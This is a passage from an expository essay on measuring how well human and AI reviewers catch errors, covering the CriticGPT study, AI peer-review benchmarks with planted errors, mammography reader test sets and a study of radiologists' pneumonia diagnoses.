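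To separate ability from difficulty with a Rasch model, the study would have needed several contractors on each bug and many bugs for each contractor. Having specialists review the same programs would also have helped. If they had caught most of the bugs, the contractors' failures would have come from a lack of knowledge, and if they had missed them too, the bugs would have been hard for almost anyone. The study had no specialists and reports the contractors as a single group. McAleese and colleagues say the contractors are representative of those who produced OpenAI's training data, and that it is "surely possible to find some people that could outperform current models". The result is good evidence about OpenAI's own reviewing in 2024 but much weaker evidence about what skilled programmers can do.

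An experiment in the paper's appendix came closer to a clean measurement. Contractors had 20 minutes to compare two solutions to a competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and pick the right one without running any code. The tests determined which solution was correct, and the errors were the model's own. The forced choice made the threshold irrelevant, because even a reviewer who distrusts everything has to pick one. The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and AI critiques did not help significantly. The researchers had sampled a great many solutions to find wrong ones that looked convincing, while the critic had only one attempt at each, and they suspect this is why the critiques did not help more.

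### False complaints and human-model teams

The contractors raised far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the models, so CriticGPT's higher catch rate might come partly from a lower threshold for reporting problems, as with reviewer D in the first section. The researchers could adjust this threshold. For each program, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total of a quality score and a bonus for every passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced more comprehensive critiques with more spurious complaints. Varying the bonus traced out a curve much like an ROC curve, but the study has no false-alarm rate on sound programs because all the test programs contained known bugs.

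Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its critique and edited it, often deleting comments and seldom adding any. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, the resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors and contained fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. The teams achieved a better tradeoff between comprehensiveness and false complaints than CriticGPT did alone at any threshold. The contractors were evidently better at judging a claim about a bug than at finding the bug themselves, a difference that their unaided catch rate does not show.

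According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure is the share of comparisons in which a rater preferred the assisted critique, not the share of bugs caught, so 50% would mean no difference.

OpenAI later chose a stricter threshold for the code reviewer it deployed. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developers accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. Comparing the reviewer's catch rate with CriticGPT's would therefore be a poor way to judge which is more skilled.

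The number of errors a reviewer misses can depend on what counts as a catch. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, Claude Haiku at a high effort setting accepted 28 wrong patches but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It missed 28 errors if only a rejection counts as a catch, and 12 if naming the defect is enough.

### People reviewing AI-written code in 2026

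Recent studies of human reviewers have mostly measured things other than the share of bugs they catch. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use AI coding agents, 51% said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents' output. Huang (2026) found in *More Code, Less Reuse* that reviewers' comments were more often neutral or positive on AI-written changes than on human-written ones, although the AI-written code contained more redundancy.

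Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two LLM-written patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one of the two patches and let them choose again. Some switched to the supposedly human patch. The code had not changed, so neither its difficulty nor the participants' skill can explain the switch. However, the experiment measures only preference, because both patches passed the relevant tests and neither contained a planted error.

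Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, came close to measuring catch rates. They tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners who reviewed four files of human-written code, parts of which were labelled as AI-written. The labels rotated, so the same passage was labelled for some participants and not for others. People looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer for more complex code, but scanned them no more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in every file to make the task realistic, but they told participants that they would not assess performance, and they did not score detection. Scoring it would have shown whether the extra time led to more catches, because the rotation would have cancelled out the difficulty of the faults.

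### Grading the difficulty of planted errors

In benchmarks for AI reviewers of scientific papers, whoever plants the errors also sets the difficulty. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 types of error. The first errors were so basic that the AI systems caught nearly all of them. Litvak then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information such as how a study had calculated its main measure. On the final set, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Those scores depend on when Litvak stopped making the errors subtler. They may also depend on how readily each system comments, since systems that made more comments tended to catch more errors, and Litvak did not check whether the other comments were correct. But GPT-5.5 made more comments with its extra reasoning switched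 off (704 instead of 512) and caught fewer errors (66 instead of 71), so the number of comments does not fully explain the scores.

When a test is too easy, reviewers score too similarly to be compared. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of buggy programs, whether the prompt asked for just a verdict or also for an explanation and a fix. Almost any difference between the prompts therefore had to appear in how often the reviewers rejected correct programs, which was 16% of the time under the fuller prompt.

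Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, varied difficulty on purpose. They had AI models plant 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, at three levels of severity:

| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Abstract and text differ in the second decimal | Swapped digits | Percentages that add up to more than 100 |
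| Mathematics | Wrong sign on a minor term | Wrong operator | Units that make no sense |
| Citations | Slightly misquoted value | Method wrongly attributed | Cited conclusion reversed |
| General | Typo | Methods and results inconsistent | Abstract contradicts the text |

Each of the twelve AI reviewers read a clean copy of a paper and three altered copies, each with one error of every type. Every capable system caught a larger share of the more severe errors. The strongest caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle ones. The systems ranked nearly the same at each severity level, so the choice of severity affected their scores much more than their ranking. On the clean copies, less than 10% of most systems' complaints were false.

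Zubeldia and colleagues warn that the levels are comparable only within one type of error. A blatant citation error may be harder to catch than a subtle numerical one, because the reviewer has to know or look up the cited paper. Severe errors are also not always easy to catch. In the CriticGPT study, where severity meant how serious a bug was, the planted bugs were both more severe and harder to catch than the natural ones.

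Two tests that look alike can also differ in who planted the errors. With the same detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 58% of those in machine learning, but a different AI model had planted the errors in each field. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models know the machine-learning literature better. But they also found that general knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, against 4 of 45 in astrophysics. The gap between 18% and 58% therefore reflects both the reviewer's knowledge and easier errors in machine learning.

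### Errors of different kinds

Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they missed were all omissions. For example, one paper no longer included the statement that the researchers had reported every measure.

The pooled score gives a rough test of whether one difficulty scale is enough. If the errors formed a single ladder from easy to hard and luck played no part, the best system would catch everything that a weaker one caught, and pooling would still give 71. If all the errors were equally hard and the systems' misses were independent, the chance that all eleven systems missed a given error would be the product of their miss rates:

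0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × … × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

The pool would then almost certainly catch all 100. The actual result lies between these extremes. Luck could explain part of the rise from 71 to 93, but Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times, and the repeat runs uncovered no further errors. More likely, the systems are good at catching different kinds of error.

Human and AI reviewers seem to differ in this way too. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied reviews of instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a software project. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of human reviewers' comments and 5.4% of AI reviewers' comments, while spelling, formatting and layout accounted for 2.8% and 19.0%, respectively. The researchers then had three AI agents review 446 proposed changes on which people had raised 1,912 valid concerns. The agents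 found between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns. The researchers think the difference between human and AI reviewers depends on whether a concern can be checked against facts or requires judging whether an instruction should exist at all, rather than on how difficult the concern is.

The contrast in what the two groups comment on supports this view better than the recovery test does. The test's list contains only concerns that people had raised, and a list built from AI comments would probably have made the human reviewers look weak. Even the best of the three agents found only 2 of the 76 concerns about structure and formatting, the subject on which AI reviewers comment most, and 5 of the 98 about unwarranted instructions. Effort also mattered, since about a third of the reviews by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were shorter than 600 characters. Still, if each group is better at its own kinds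 of error, the mix of errors in the test will determine which group scores higher, and a single ability score would not show this.

A study of naturally occurring flaws suggests the same thing. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. About 26% of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human reviewer had raised. The overlap between pairs of AI reviewers was 21%, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. If AI reviewers also miss the same flaws, keeping only the planted errors that one AI misses will produce a test that is hard for other AIs but not necessarily for people.

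### Planted errors and real ones

The main objection to planted errors is that real ones may be easier or harder to catch. McAleese and colleagues also tested reviewers on natural ChatGPT bugs, and found them less severe and easier for people to catch than the planted ones. But the natural bugs came from cases where an earlier rater had already noticed a clear problem, which selects for easy bugs.

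Suppose a program contains 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle. Any reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each obvious error and a 20% chance of catching each subtle one, so the true average catch rate is 50%. The first reviewer catches 40 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. If those 50 become the test set, an equally skilled second reviewer will catch 34 of them, or 68%. The errors the first reviewer missed are biased the other way. Of those, 10 are obvious and 40 are subtle, so the second reviewer will catch 16, or 32%.

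CriticGPT's results suggest that people overlook natural errors. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison is loose because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT criticised, and persuasive but false critiques could have misled some contractors.

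Training on planted errors can also distort a comparison. CriticGPT had learned mainly from planted bugs and tended to miss types of error that were rare among them. Without the search over candidate critiques, it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs. This is differential item functioning, as described in the first section, because the planted bugs were easier for the reviewer that had trained on similar ones. Human reviewers who are often tested on bugs planted by the same people might also learn those people's habits.

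Checking for traces of the planting is one way to make planted errors more informative. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code, and the smaller models struggled, which suggests that the planted bugs had no obvious giveaway.

Researchers can also match the planted errors to real ones by type and severity, or reweight the results afterwards. If reviewers catch 90% of calculation errors and 30% of omissions, a test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 60%. If omissions make up 80% of the errors in real work, the reweighted rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%. The real mix is hard to find out. Litvak suggests dividing the number of errors found of each type by the catch rate for that type. Ten errors found at a catch rate of 10% would imply 100 errors in total. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones of the same type,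 and it fails for a type that nobody ever catches. Auditors also have to estimate errors that nobody has seen.

A measurer can also include real errors that reviewers missed and that surfaced later, when the software failed or a user complained. In the example above, combining the 50 errors caught in review with the 50 missed ones brings the second reviewer's catch rate back to the true 50%. This works only if every missed error eventually surfaces, and a bug that never causes a visible failure may not. Mammography test sets use real cancers rather than planted ones. For code, Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's automated reviewer on real issues that programmers had confirmed, and it caught a larger share of the issues in human-written code than of those in code written by Codex. Errors in AI-written code may therefore be harder to catch, but the test contained only issues that people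 had already identified, and which issues people identify may differ between the two kinds of code.

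## Mammography test sets with known answers

Breast screening programmes test their reviewers, usually called readers, on real cancers instead of planted ones. Readers look at each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Routine work reveals their skill slowly because cancer is rare. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, put the incidence at about seven cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a reader who checks 2,000 women a year, the minimum in Australia, would see about 14 cancers, and some of the ones they miss are found only years later. A test set presents about 20 cancers in one sitting. Britain began its PERFORMS scheme in 1991, and every reader in the national screening programme takes part. The Australian equivalent is BREAST, the BreastScreen Reader Assessment Strategy.

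### The scores BREAST gives

A BREAST set contains the mammograms of 60 women, with four images each. Twenty of the women have a cancer that a biopsy confirmed. The other 40 count as normal because their next screening, two years later, was also clear. For each woman the reader gives a rating from 1 (no significant abnormality) to 5 (malignant) and marks the location of anything suspicious. A rating of 3 or more counts as a flag. The last column shows the scores of an imaginary reader:

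| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of cancer cases rated 3 or more | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of normal cases rated 1 or 2 | 32 of 40 = 80% |
| Location sensitivity | Share of cancers marked in the right place | 13 of 20 = 65% |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Chance that a random cancer case has a higher rating than a random normal one, with ties counting half | 704 of 800 pairs = 0.88 |

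Sensitivity is the catch rate, specificity is 100% minus the false-alarm rate, and the AUC does not depend on the cut-off. Location sensitivity excludes lucky catches. For example, a reader who recalls a woman because of a harmless shadow in her left breast, when the cancer is in the right one, gets credit for sensitivity but not for location sensitivity. BREAST also gives a combined score, the JAFROC figure of merit, which compares the ratings of correctly located cancers with the ratings of false marks on normal cases.

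Everyone who reads a set judges mammograms from the same 60 women, so harder cases cannot explain why one reader outscores another. Tavakoli Taba, Hossain and colleagues (2016), in *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers*, gave a set to 31 Australian radiologists, whose JAFROC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.91. Those who read more than 10,000 mammograms a year tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.39). Small gaps between individuals mean little, though, because missing a single cancer lowers a reader's sensitivity by five percentage points.

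Groups are easier to compare. Chen (2016), in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, reports that 59 newcomers to PERFORMS correctly recalled 73% of the cancer cases in a set, while 726 experienced readers recalled 86% of the same cases. The abstract describes the newcomers' specificity as lower too, but its figures show it as higher (85.9% against 83.6%). Either way, the experienced readers were better at distinguishing cancer from normal cases. Their d' is about 2.1, against 1.7 for the newcomers, using the figures as printed, and 2.2 against 1.6 if the two specificities are swapped.

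### Nine workshops with nine sets

The comparison becomes much weaker when groups read different sets. Gandomkar, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances*, collected BREAST results from 905 radiologists and breast physicians at nine workshops, each with its own set. If one workshop's readers averaged an AUC of 0.86 and another's 0.80, the gap could come from the readers or the sets, as with the medical and contract reviewers in the first section.

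Gandomkar and colleagues had a partial solution, because five radiologists had read cases from several sets. All five read six of the sets, and four read the other three. These radiologists can link the sets much as anchor items link groups of reviewers. If they averaged 0.88 on the first workshop's set and 0.82 on the second's, the whole gap between the workshops would come from the sets' difficulty.

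The researchers ranked the sets from 1 (easiest) to 9 (hardest) by the five radiologists' average JAFROC scores, then used the rank, along with each reader's experience and workload, in a model to predict that reader's results. The model's AUC predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual scores. Ranks show only the order of difficulty, so the model could not account for whether the difference between two sets was trivial or large. Comparing the sets by the five radiologists' scores also assumes that their skill stayed the same from set to set. BREAST shows readers their mistakes after every set, so the five may have improved, which would make the later sets look easier.

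Obvious features of the cases, such as cancer size, would have been a poor substitute for this link. The set with the largest cancers, averaging 12.8 mm, was the third hardest, while the second easiest set had cancers averaging 5.9 mm. Expert opinion seems little better. *Global Radiomic Features from Mammography for Predicting Difficult-To-Interpret Normal Cases* (Siviengphanom, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2023) reports that the difficulty experts assign to normal cases rarely matches the errors readers make on them, and that there is no reliable way to standardise sets. This casts some doubt on *Radiologist Self-training*, which treats seven BREAST sets as equally difficult when comparing readings at workshops with readings in clinics.

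An AI system could also link sets, because a fixed version of it doesn't learn from one set to the next. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* tested an AI on ten PERFORMS sets that people had read between 2012 and 2023. The AI's scores could be used to equate the sets only if cases that are harder for the AI are also harder for people by the same amount, which is doubtful.

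### Estimating difficulty from other readers' errors

The usual measure of a case's difficulty is the share of readers who get it wrong. Tao, Gandomkar and colleagues (2023), in *Using Radiomics-Based Machine Learning to Create Targeted Test Sets*, calculated this share separately for two cohorts who read the same 60 cases. One was 20 radiologists from an Asian country where few women attend screening, and the other was 16 from a Pacific country with a well-attended national programme. For normal cases, difficulty was the share of the cohort that raised a false alarm. For cancers, the researchers calculated both the share that missed the cancer and the share that did not mark it in the right place. They then sorted the cases into easy, medium and difficult thirds for each cohort.

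With so few readers, the estimates are rough. If half of all such radiologists would get a case wrong, the error rate in a cohort of 20 could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Each reader's mistake also adds five percentage points to the case's error rate, so anyone using these rates to adjust a reader's score for difficulty should exclude that reader's own answer.

The measure also depends on who the readers are. Weak readers make every case look hard. Readers who flag cases too readily make normal cases look hard and cancers look easy, even if they are average at telling the two apart. Siviengphanom and colleagues ranked 361 normal cases from all nine BREAST sets by the share of readers who wrongly flagged them. But each set had its own readers, between 33 and 206, and about a quarter of the 537 readers overall were trainees, so a case could rank as difficult partly because many trainees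 read it.

A Rasch model can correct for differences in overall ability if shared cases or readers connect the data. *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* applied this model to children's X-rays and found differential item functioning between subgroups of participants in fewer than 1% of the images, so a single difficulty scale worked well there.

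That may not hold for radiologists from different countries. Tao and colleagues cite research in which Vietnamese radiologists were more likely to overlook star-shaped lesions with spiky edges, while Australian radiologists had trouble with vague areas of density. They suggest that training differs between countries, as does experience with particular kinds of breast tissue and lesion. Their own models used overall image texture to predict which normal cases would cause false alarms, and did so better for cohort A than for cohort B (average AUCs of 0.90 and 0.75). If difficulty varies by group in this way, no single correction will make a set fair to both. A set with many spiky lesions, for example, would favour the Australians.

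### Treating readers and cases as samples

Even when everyone reads the same set, the result depends on which readers took part and which cases the set contained. Multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis treats both as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each contributes to the uncertainty. Radiology researchers use it mainly to compare two kinds of imaging.

A simplified example shows the two sources. Suppose that readers' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, a variance of 36. Suppose also that replacing one set of 60 cases with another moves everyone's score up or down together, with a standard deviation of 4 points, a variance of 16. Leaving out the noise in individual readings, the variance of the average score of r readers on k cases is

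variance = 36/r + 16 × 60/k

| Readers | Cases | Variance from readers | Variance from cases | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60 | 4 | 16 | 4.5 points |
| 36 | 60 | 1 | 16 | 4.1 points |
| 9 | 240 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 points |

The last two rows each require 2,160 readings. Adding readers barely helps, because they all read the same 60 cases and are all affected by which cases happened to be chosen.

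Shared luck in the choice of cases cancels out when two groups read the same set. With nine readers in each group, the difference between the groups then has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8 and a standard error of 2.8 points. If each group reads its own set, as in the workshops, the variance is 4 + 4 + 16 + 16 = 40 and the standard error is 6.3 points. The luck cancels only if the cases are equally hard for both groups, which the comparison between countries puts in doubt.

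The number of patients a reader study needs depends on whether its conclusion is meant to apply beyond the readers and patients in the study. Hillis and Schartz (2018) give an example in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, based on a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. They calculate how many patients a new study with five readers would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. It would need 126 patients for a conclusion about those five readers and patients in general, 166 for one about readers in general but only the patients studied, and 213 for one about both readers and patients in general. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough for the last of these conclusions.

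MRMC analysis accounts for random variation in which cases are drawn, but it cannot correct for deliberate selection. A senior radiologist chooses the BREAST cases, and Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, say that the designers made the sets difficult on purpose. At best, the calculated uncertainty applies to other sets chosen in the same way, not to the cases readers see in ordinary screening.

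### Test scores and clinical work

Qenam and colleagues linked the test results of 41 readers in New South Wales to their screening records. They compared each reader's cancer detection rate in the two years before the year of the first test with the rate in the two years after it. The change in detection rate correlated with test-set sensitivity at 0.69 and with specificity at −0.53, so readers who raised more false alarms on the test tended to improve their detection rate more. Its correlations with the AUC and the JAFROC score were below 0.1.

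This pattern points to the threshold. The first two rows below are medians from the study, and the last two are rough calculations from them:

| | Detection rate rose (28 readers) | Detection rate fell (13 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92.5% | 85% |
| Specificity | 66.5% | 83% |
| d' | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| c | −0.5 | 0.0 |

The two groups were about equally good at telling cancers from normal cases, but the readers whose detection rate rose flagged cases more readily.

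The correlation of 0.69 concerns a change over time, so it does not show that readers with high test scores find more cancers at work. It also does not show that the test caused the improvement, because the analysis had no comparison group of readers who never took one. An earlier study by the same team did compare test-takers with other readers, and found that the test-takers improved. Readers who started recalling more women would find more cancers without becoming more skilled, and this analysis did not include recall rates. The team had previously found that recall rates fell after readers took test sets, which counts against that explanation for readers in general, but not necessarily for those who improved most.

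Chance also plays a large part in the changes. The median reader in the study checked about 3,800 women a year and would find about 42 cancers in two years. Chance alone would typically change such a reader's detection rate by about 12 cancers per 10,000 women from one two-year period to the next. The median rate in the group that improved rose by about 10 per 10,000, from 52.7 to 62.4. That group also started with a lower rate than the other, as one would expect if some of its members had been unlucky before the test.

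British evidence on actual levels of performance suggests a weak link with test scores. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data*, sorted 447 readers into four groups by their detection and recall rates over three years. Readers with high detection rates had significantly higher AUCs on the PERFORMS test than readers who did poorly on both measures. But the reported test statistic implies that the four groups account for only about 4% of the variation in AUC.

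Soh and colleagues removed differences in difficulty by giving ten readers their own past cases. Each reader got 200 examinations, and the researchers measured how closely the new ratings agreed with the original ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.72 when they reread the cases in the clinic and 0.73 in a laboratory. It was 0.69 when they did not have the women's earlier mammograms for comparison. Even when five other readers read one set twice under identical conditions, the agreement between their two readings was only 0.77.

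Median sensitivity was higher on the test than in the original readings, though not significantly. The choice of cases would tend to produce such a rise. The researchers aimed to include ten cancers the reader had originally found and ten the reader had missed, which sets the original sensitivity at about 50%. Readers who normally catch more than half of cancers should score above 50% on a second reading, because some of their original misses were due to chance.

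### Rare cancers and the knowledge of being tested

A third of the women in a BREAST set have cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in screening. The radiologists in the study by Gandomkar and colleagues wrongly flagged about 25% of the normal cases. Their rate in everyday screening must be lower, because Australian standards call for recalling no more than 10% of women at their first screening and 5% at later ones. Some of the gap probably comes from the difficult normal cases in the sets, and some from radiologists using a lower threshold for flagging cases in the test.

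People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory experiment in which participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this on working radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones, under fictitious patient names, into the routine work of a Boston hospital, where 14 radiologists read them. The added cases raised the share of cancers only to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session of about three hours. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the 14 radiologists had missed 30% of the same cancers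 in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

The cases were identical, so their difficulty cannot explain the change. A shift in the threshold explains some of it. Under the standard signal-detection model, a shift large enough to raise false alarms from 20% to 27% would have cut misses from 30% to about 23%. The further drop to 12% suggests that the radiologists also discriminated better in the laboratory (a d' of 1.8 instead of 1.4). With only 50 normal cases, however, the false-alarm rates are too uncertain to confirm this.

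Unlike in clinical work, cancers were common in the laboratory session and the radiologists knew that researchers were testing them. Evans and colleagues think the rarity of cancer in clinical work is the more likely cause, because motivation should have been higher when the patients seemed real. They could not vary the two factors separately, because radiologists would notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with 1% cancers would require reading thousands of normal cases.

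Laboratory experiments can isolate part of the effect of cancer's rarity. *Impact of prevalence and case distribution in lab-based diagnostic imaging studies* (2019) reports five reader studies, each with 20 radiologists. As cancers became more common, sensitivity rose and specificity fell, while the AUC changed by at most 0.02, as would be expected if the radiologists lowered their threshold for reporting cancer. The AUC is therefore a safer basis than sensitivity for generalizing test results to clinical work.

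Knowing they are being tested may also make people perform worse. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists performed significantly better, and differed less from one another, when reading mammograms in the clinic than when rereading the same ones in a laboratory. Soh and colleagues point out that computer-aided diagnosis was available only for the clinical readings. The experiments therefore conflict on whether testing inflates readers' performance, and there is no standard correction.

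### Recording suspicion during real screening

The Dutch ROCS trial avoided the problem by collecting ratings during ordinary screening. Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* that routine data are not enough because they contain only the decision to recall or not, which gives a single point on the ROC curve instead of the whole curve.

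The researchers could not alter the certified software on the workstations, so they put a tablet beside each one. After reading a case, the radiologist swiped across a coloured bar running from "normal" to "malignant", and the tablet stored the position as a score from −100 to +100. A webcam photographed the case number on the screen. Any case the radiologist wanted to recall had to score above zero. The procedure slowed reading by about 8% in a pilot session. The radiologists knew about the study, but their decisions affected real patients and cancers were as rare as usual.

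*Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 21 radiologists and 40,829 readings. The trial took its ground truth from medical follow-up, including cancers diagnosed within two years of a clear screening. Individual radiologists flagged 2.26% of the examinations. They flagged 236 of the 315 readings that involved a cancer (75%) and 1.7% of the others. The average AUC was 0.91.

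If the bell curves of signal detection theory were equally wide, a 75% catch rate with 1.7% false alarms would imply an AUC of about 0.98. The measured AUC is 0.91 because some women who had cancer received very low suspicion scores. Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see, but the AUC still counts them. Sechopoulos and colleagues note that only about half of the cancers diagnosed between screenings are visible on the earlier mammogram. They planned to have experts grade such cancers as not visible, showing minimal signs, or missed, which would separate reader errors from limits of the image.

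The curve also shows what a different threshold would achieve. Radiologists currently flag about four women for every cancer they catch. Van der Waal and colleagues estimate that flagging one percentage point more of the examinations would find another 0.29 cancers per 1,000, or one for every 34 additional flags, while flagging one point less would miss another 0.65 per 1,000. They conclude that the present threshold is about right for the Netherlands. An earlier Dutch laboratory study also found that the benefit levels off at recall rates between 2% and 3%, but it predicted too few cancers. It predicted 4.5 per 1,000 at a recall rate of 2%, and the programme later found 6.3 per 1,000 at 2.14%.

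ROCS measured the programme well, but it is a poor way to compare individual radiologists. Each radiologist contributed about 15 readings of cancers on average. With that many, a radiologist who truly catches 75% of cancers would typically score about 11 percentage points too high or too low by chance. The radiologists also read mammograms from largely different women, at five centres, and the researchers did not try to balance the cases between them.

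## Radiologists assigned chest X-rays almost at random

Random assignment would have balanced the cases between radiologists in the Dutch screening trial, on average. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) found nearly random assignment in US Veterans Health Administration emergency departments, where radiologists check chest X-rays for pneumonia. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2022.

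The researchers began with about 5.5 million X-rays taken from October 1999 to September 2015 at 104 local units called stations. They dropped patients with another emergency chest X-ray in the previous 30 days, records with missing data, and radiologists with very few cases. That left 4,663,840 X-rays and 3,199 radiologists. All the data came from ordinary medical records.

### Checking that the assignment was random

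A chest X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call. Patients differ between hospitals, between day and night, and between winter and summer, so the researchers adjusted for the station, the hour, the day of the week and the month. After that adjustment, which radiologist gets which patient should be random. Over many patients, different radiologists' X-rays would then be equally difficult on average and include the same share of pneumonia cases.

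The study depends heavily on this assumption because it attributes a pattern of both diagnosing more pneumonia and missing more of it to lower skill. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains that a radiologist who received sicker patients could show the same pattern without being any less skilled.

Chan and colleagues tested the assumption with 77 variables describing the patients and the X-ray requests, including age, earlier illnesses and blood pressure. The variables strongly predicted whether a patient would receive a pneumonia diagnosis, with an F-statistic of 608. An F-statistic is around 1 when variables predict nothing. The variables were much worse at predicting whether the patient's radiologist often diagnosed pneumonia, with an F-statistic of 2.3. The F-statistic for this second prediction fell to 1.4 when the researchers selected 44 stations where patients'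 ages did not differ detectably between radiologists, which is still slightly more than chance would easily explain.

With millions of records, even a trivial imbalance is detectable, so the size of an imbalance matters more than whether it can be detected. The researchers used the 77 variables to predict each patient's risk of leaving with undiagnosed pneumonia. For each extra percentage point in a radiologist's diagnosis rate, this predicted risk rose by 0.10 points across all stations and by 0.02 points in the 44 balanced ones. The actual rate of missed pneumonia, adjusted for the same variables, rose by 0.29 points across all stations and by 0.34 points in the balanced ones. If uneven caseloads explained this increase, it should have been smaller in the balanced stations, but it was slightly larger. The researchers also tried 1,024 combinations of control variables, and none brought the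 result near zero.

Differences that the records don't capture could still matter. Some stations have several sites, and some have radiologists who read chest X-rays only when the regular radiologists are unavailable. In either case, certain radiologists could see a different kind of patient.

### What the records reveal about errors

A radiologist's diagnosis rate is the share of their patients who receive a pneumonia diagnosis at the time of the X-ray. The miss rate is the share of all their patients, including healthy ones, who leave with undiagnosed pneumonia. The catch rate is the share of pneumonia cases that the radiologist diagnoses. If 5% of patients have pneumonia and the miss rate is 1%, the catch rate is 80% rather than 99%, because the radiologist diagnoses four of every five cases.

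Researchers can learn who had pneumonia only among patients who leave without a diagnosis, because those who have it tend to get worse and come back. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when such a patient received a pneumonia diagnosis at any Veterans Health Administration facility between 12 hours and 10 days after the X-ray. Patients who are diagnosed nearly always get antibiotics, and after that it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia. The records therefore show misses but not false alarms. Many kinds of oversight have the same gap, because once a reviewer has rejected an AI's answer, usually nobody finds out whether it was right.

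### The test for differences in skill

The central argument doesn't require an estimate of how common pneumonia is. Suppose all radiologists are equally good at telling pneumonia from other conditions and differ only in their threshold for diagnosing it. They then all lie on the same ROC curve. A radiologist with a lower threshold diagnoses more patients and should miss fewer cases, because some of the extra patients will have pneumonia. Each extra diagnosis can prevent at most one miss, so if one radiologist's diagnosis rate is one percentage point higher than another's, their miss rate should be between zero and one point lower.

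In the data, missed cases rose by 0.29 points. Patients who happened to get a radiologist with a high diagnosis rate were more likely to go home with undiagnosed pneumonia. Differences in threshold alone cannot produce this, so the radiologists must differ in skill. The less skilled ones must also tend to diagnose more, because if skill were unrelated to the diagnosis rate, missed cases would still fall overall as the diagnosis rate rose.

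To measure the relationship between diagnosis and miss rates, the researchers gave each patient's radiologist a diagnosis rate based only on that radiologist's other patients. A patient who receives a diagnosis cannot also count as a miss, so including the patient's own result would create a negative link between the two rates by chance alone. A simpler calculation that does include it gives a smaller but still positive slope of 0.08.

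An example shows how the same reasoning can rank two radiologists. Each has 1,000 patients, and random assignment gives them about the same number with pneumonia:

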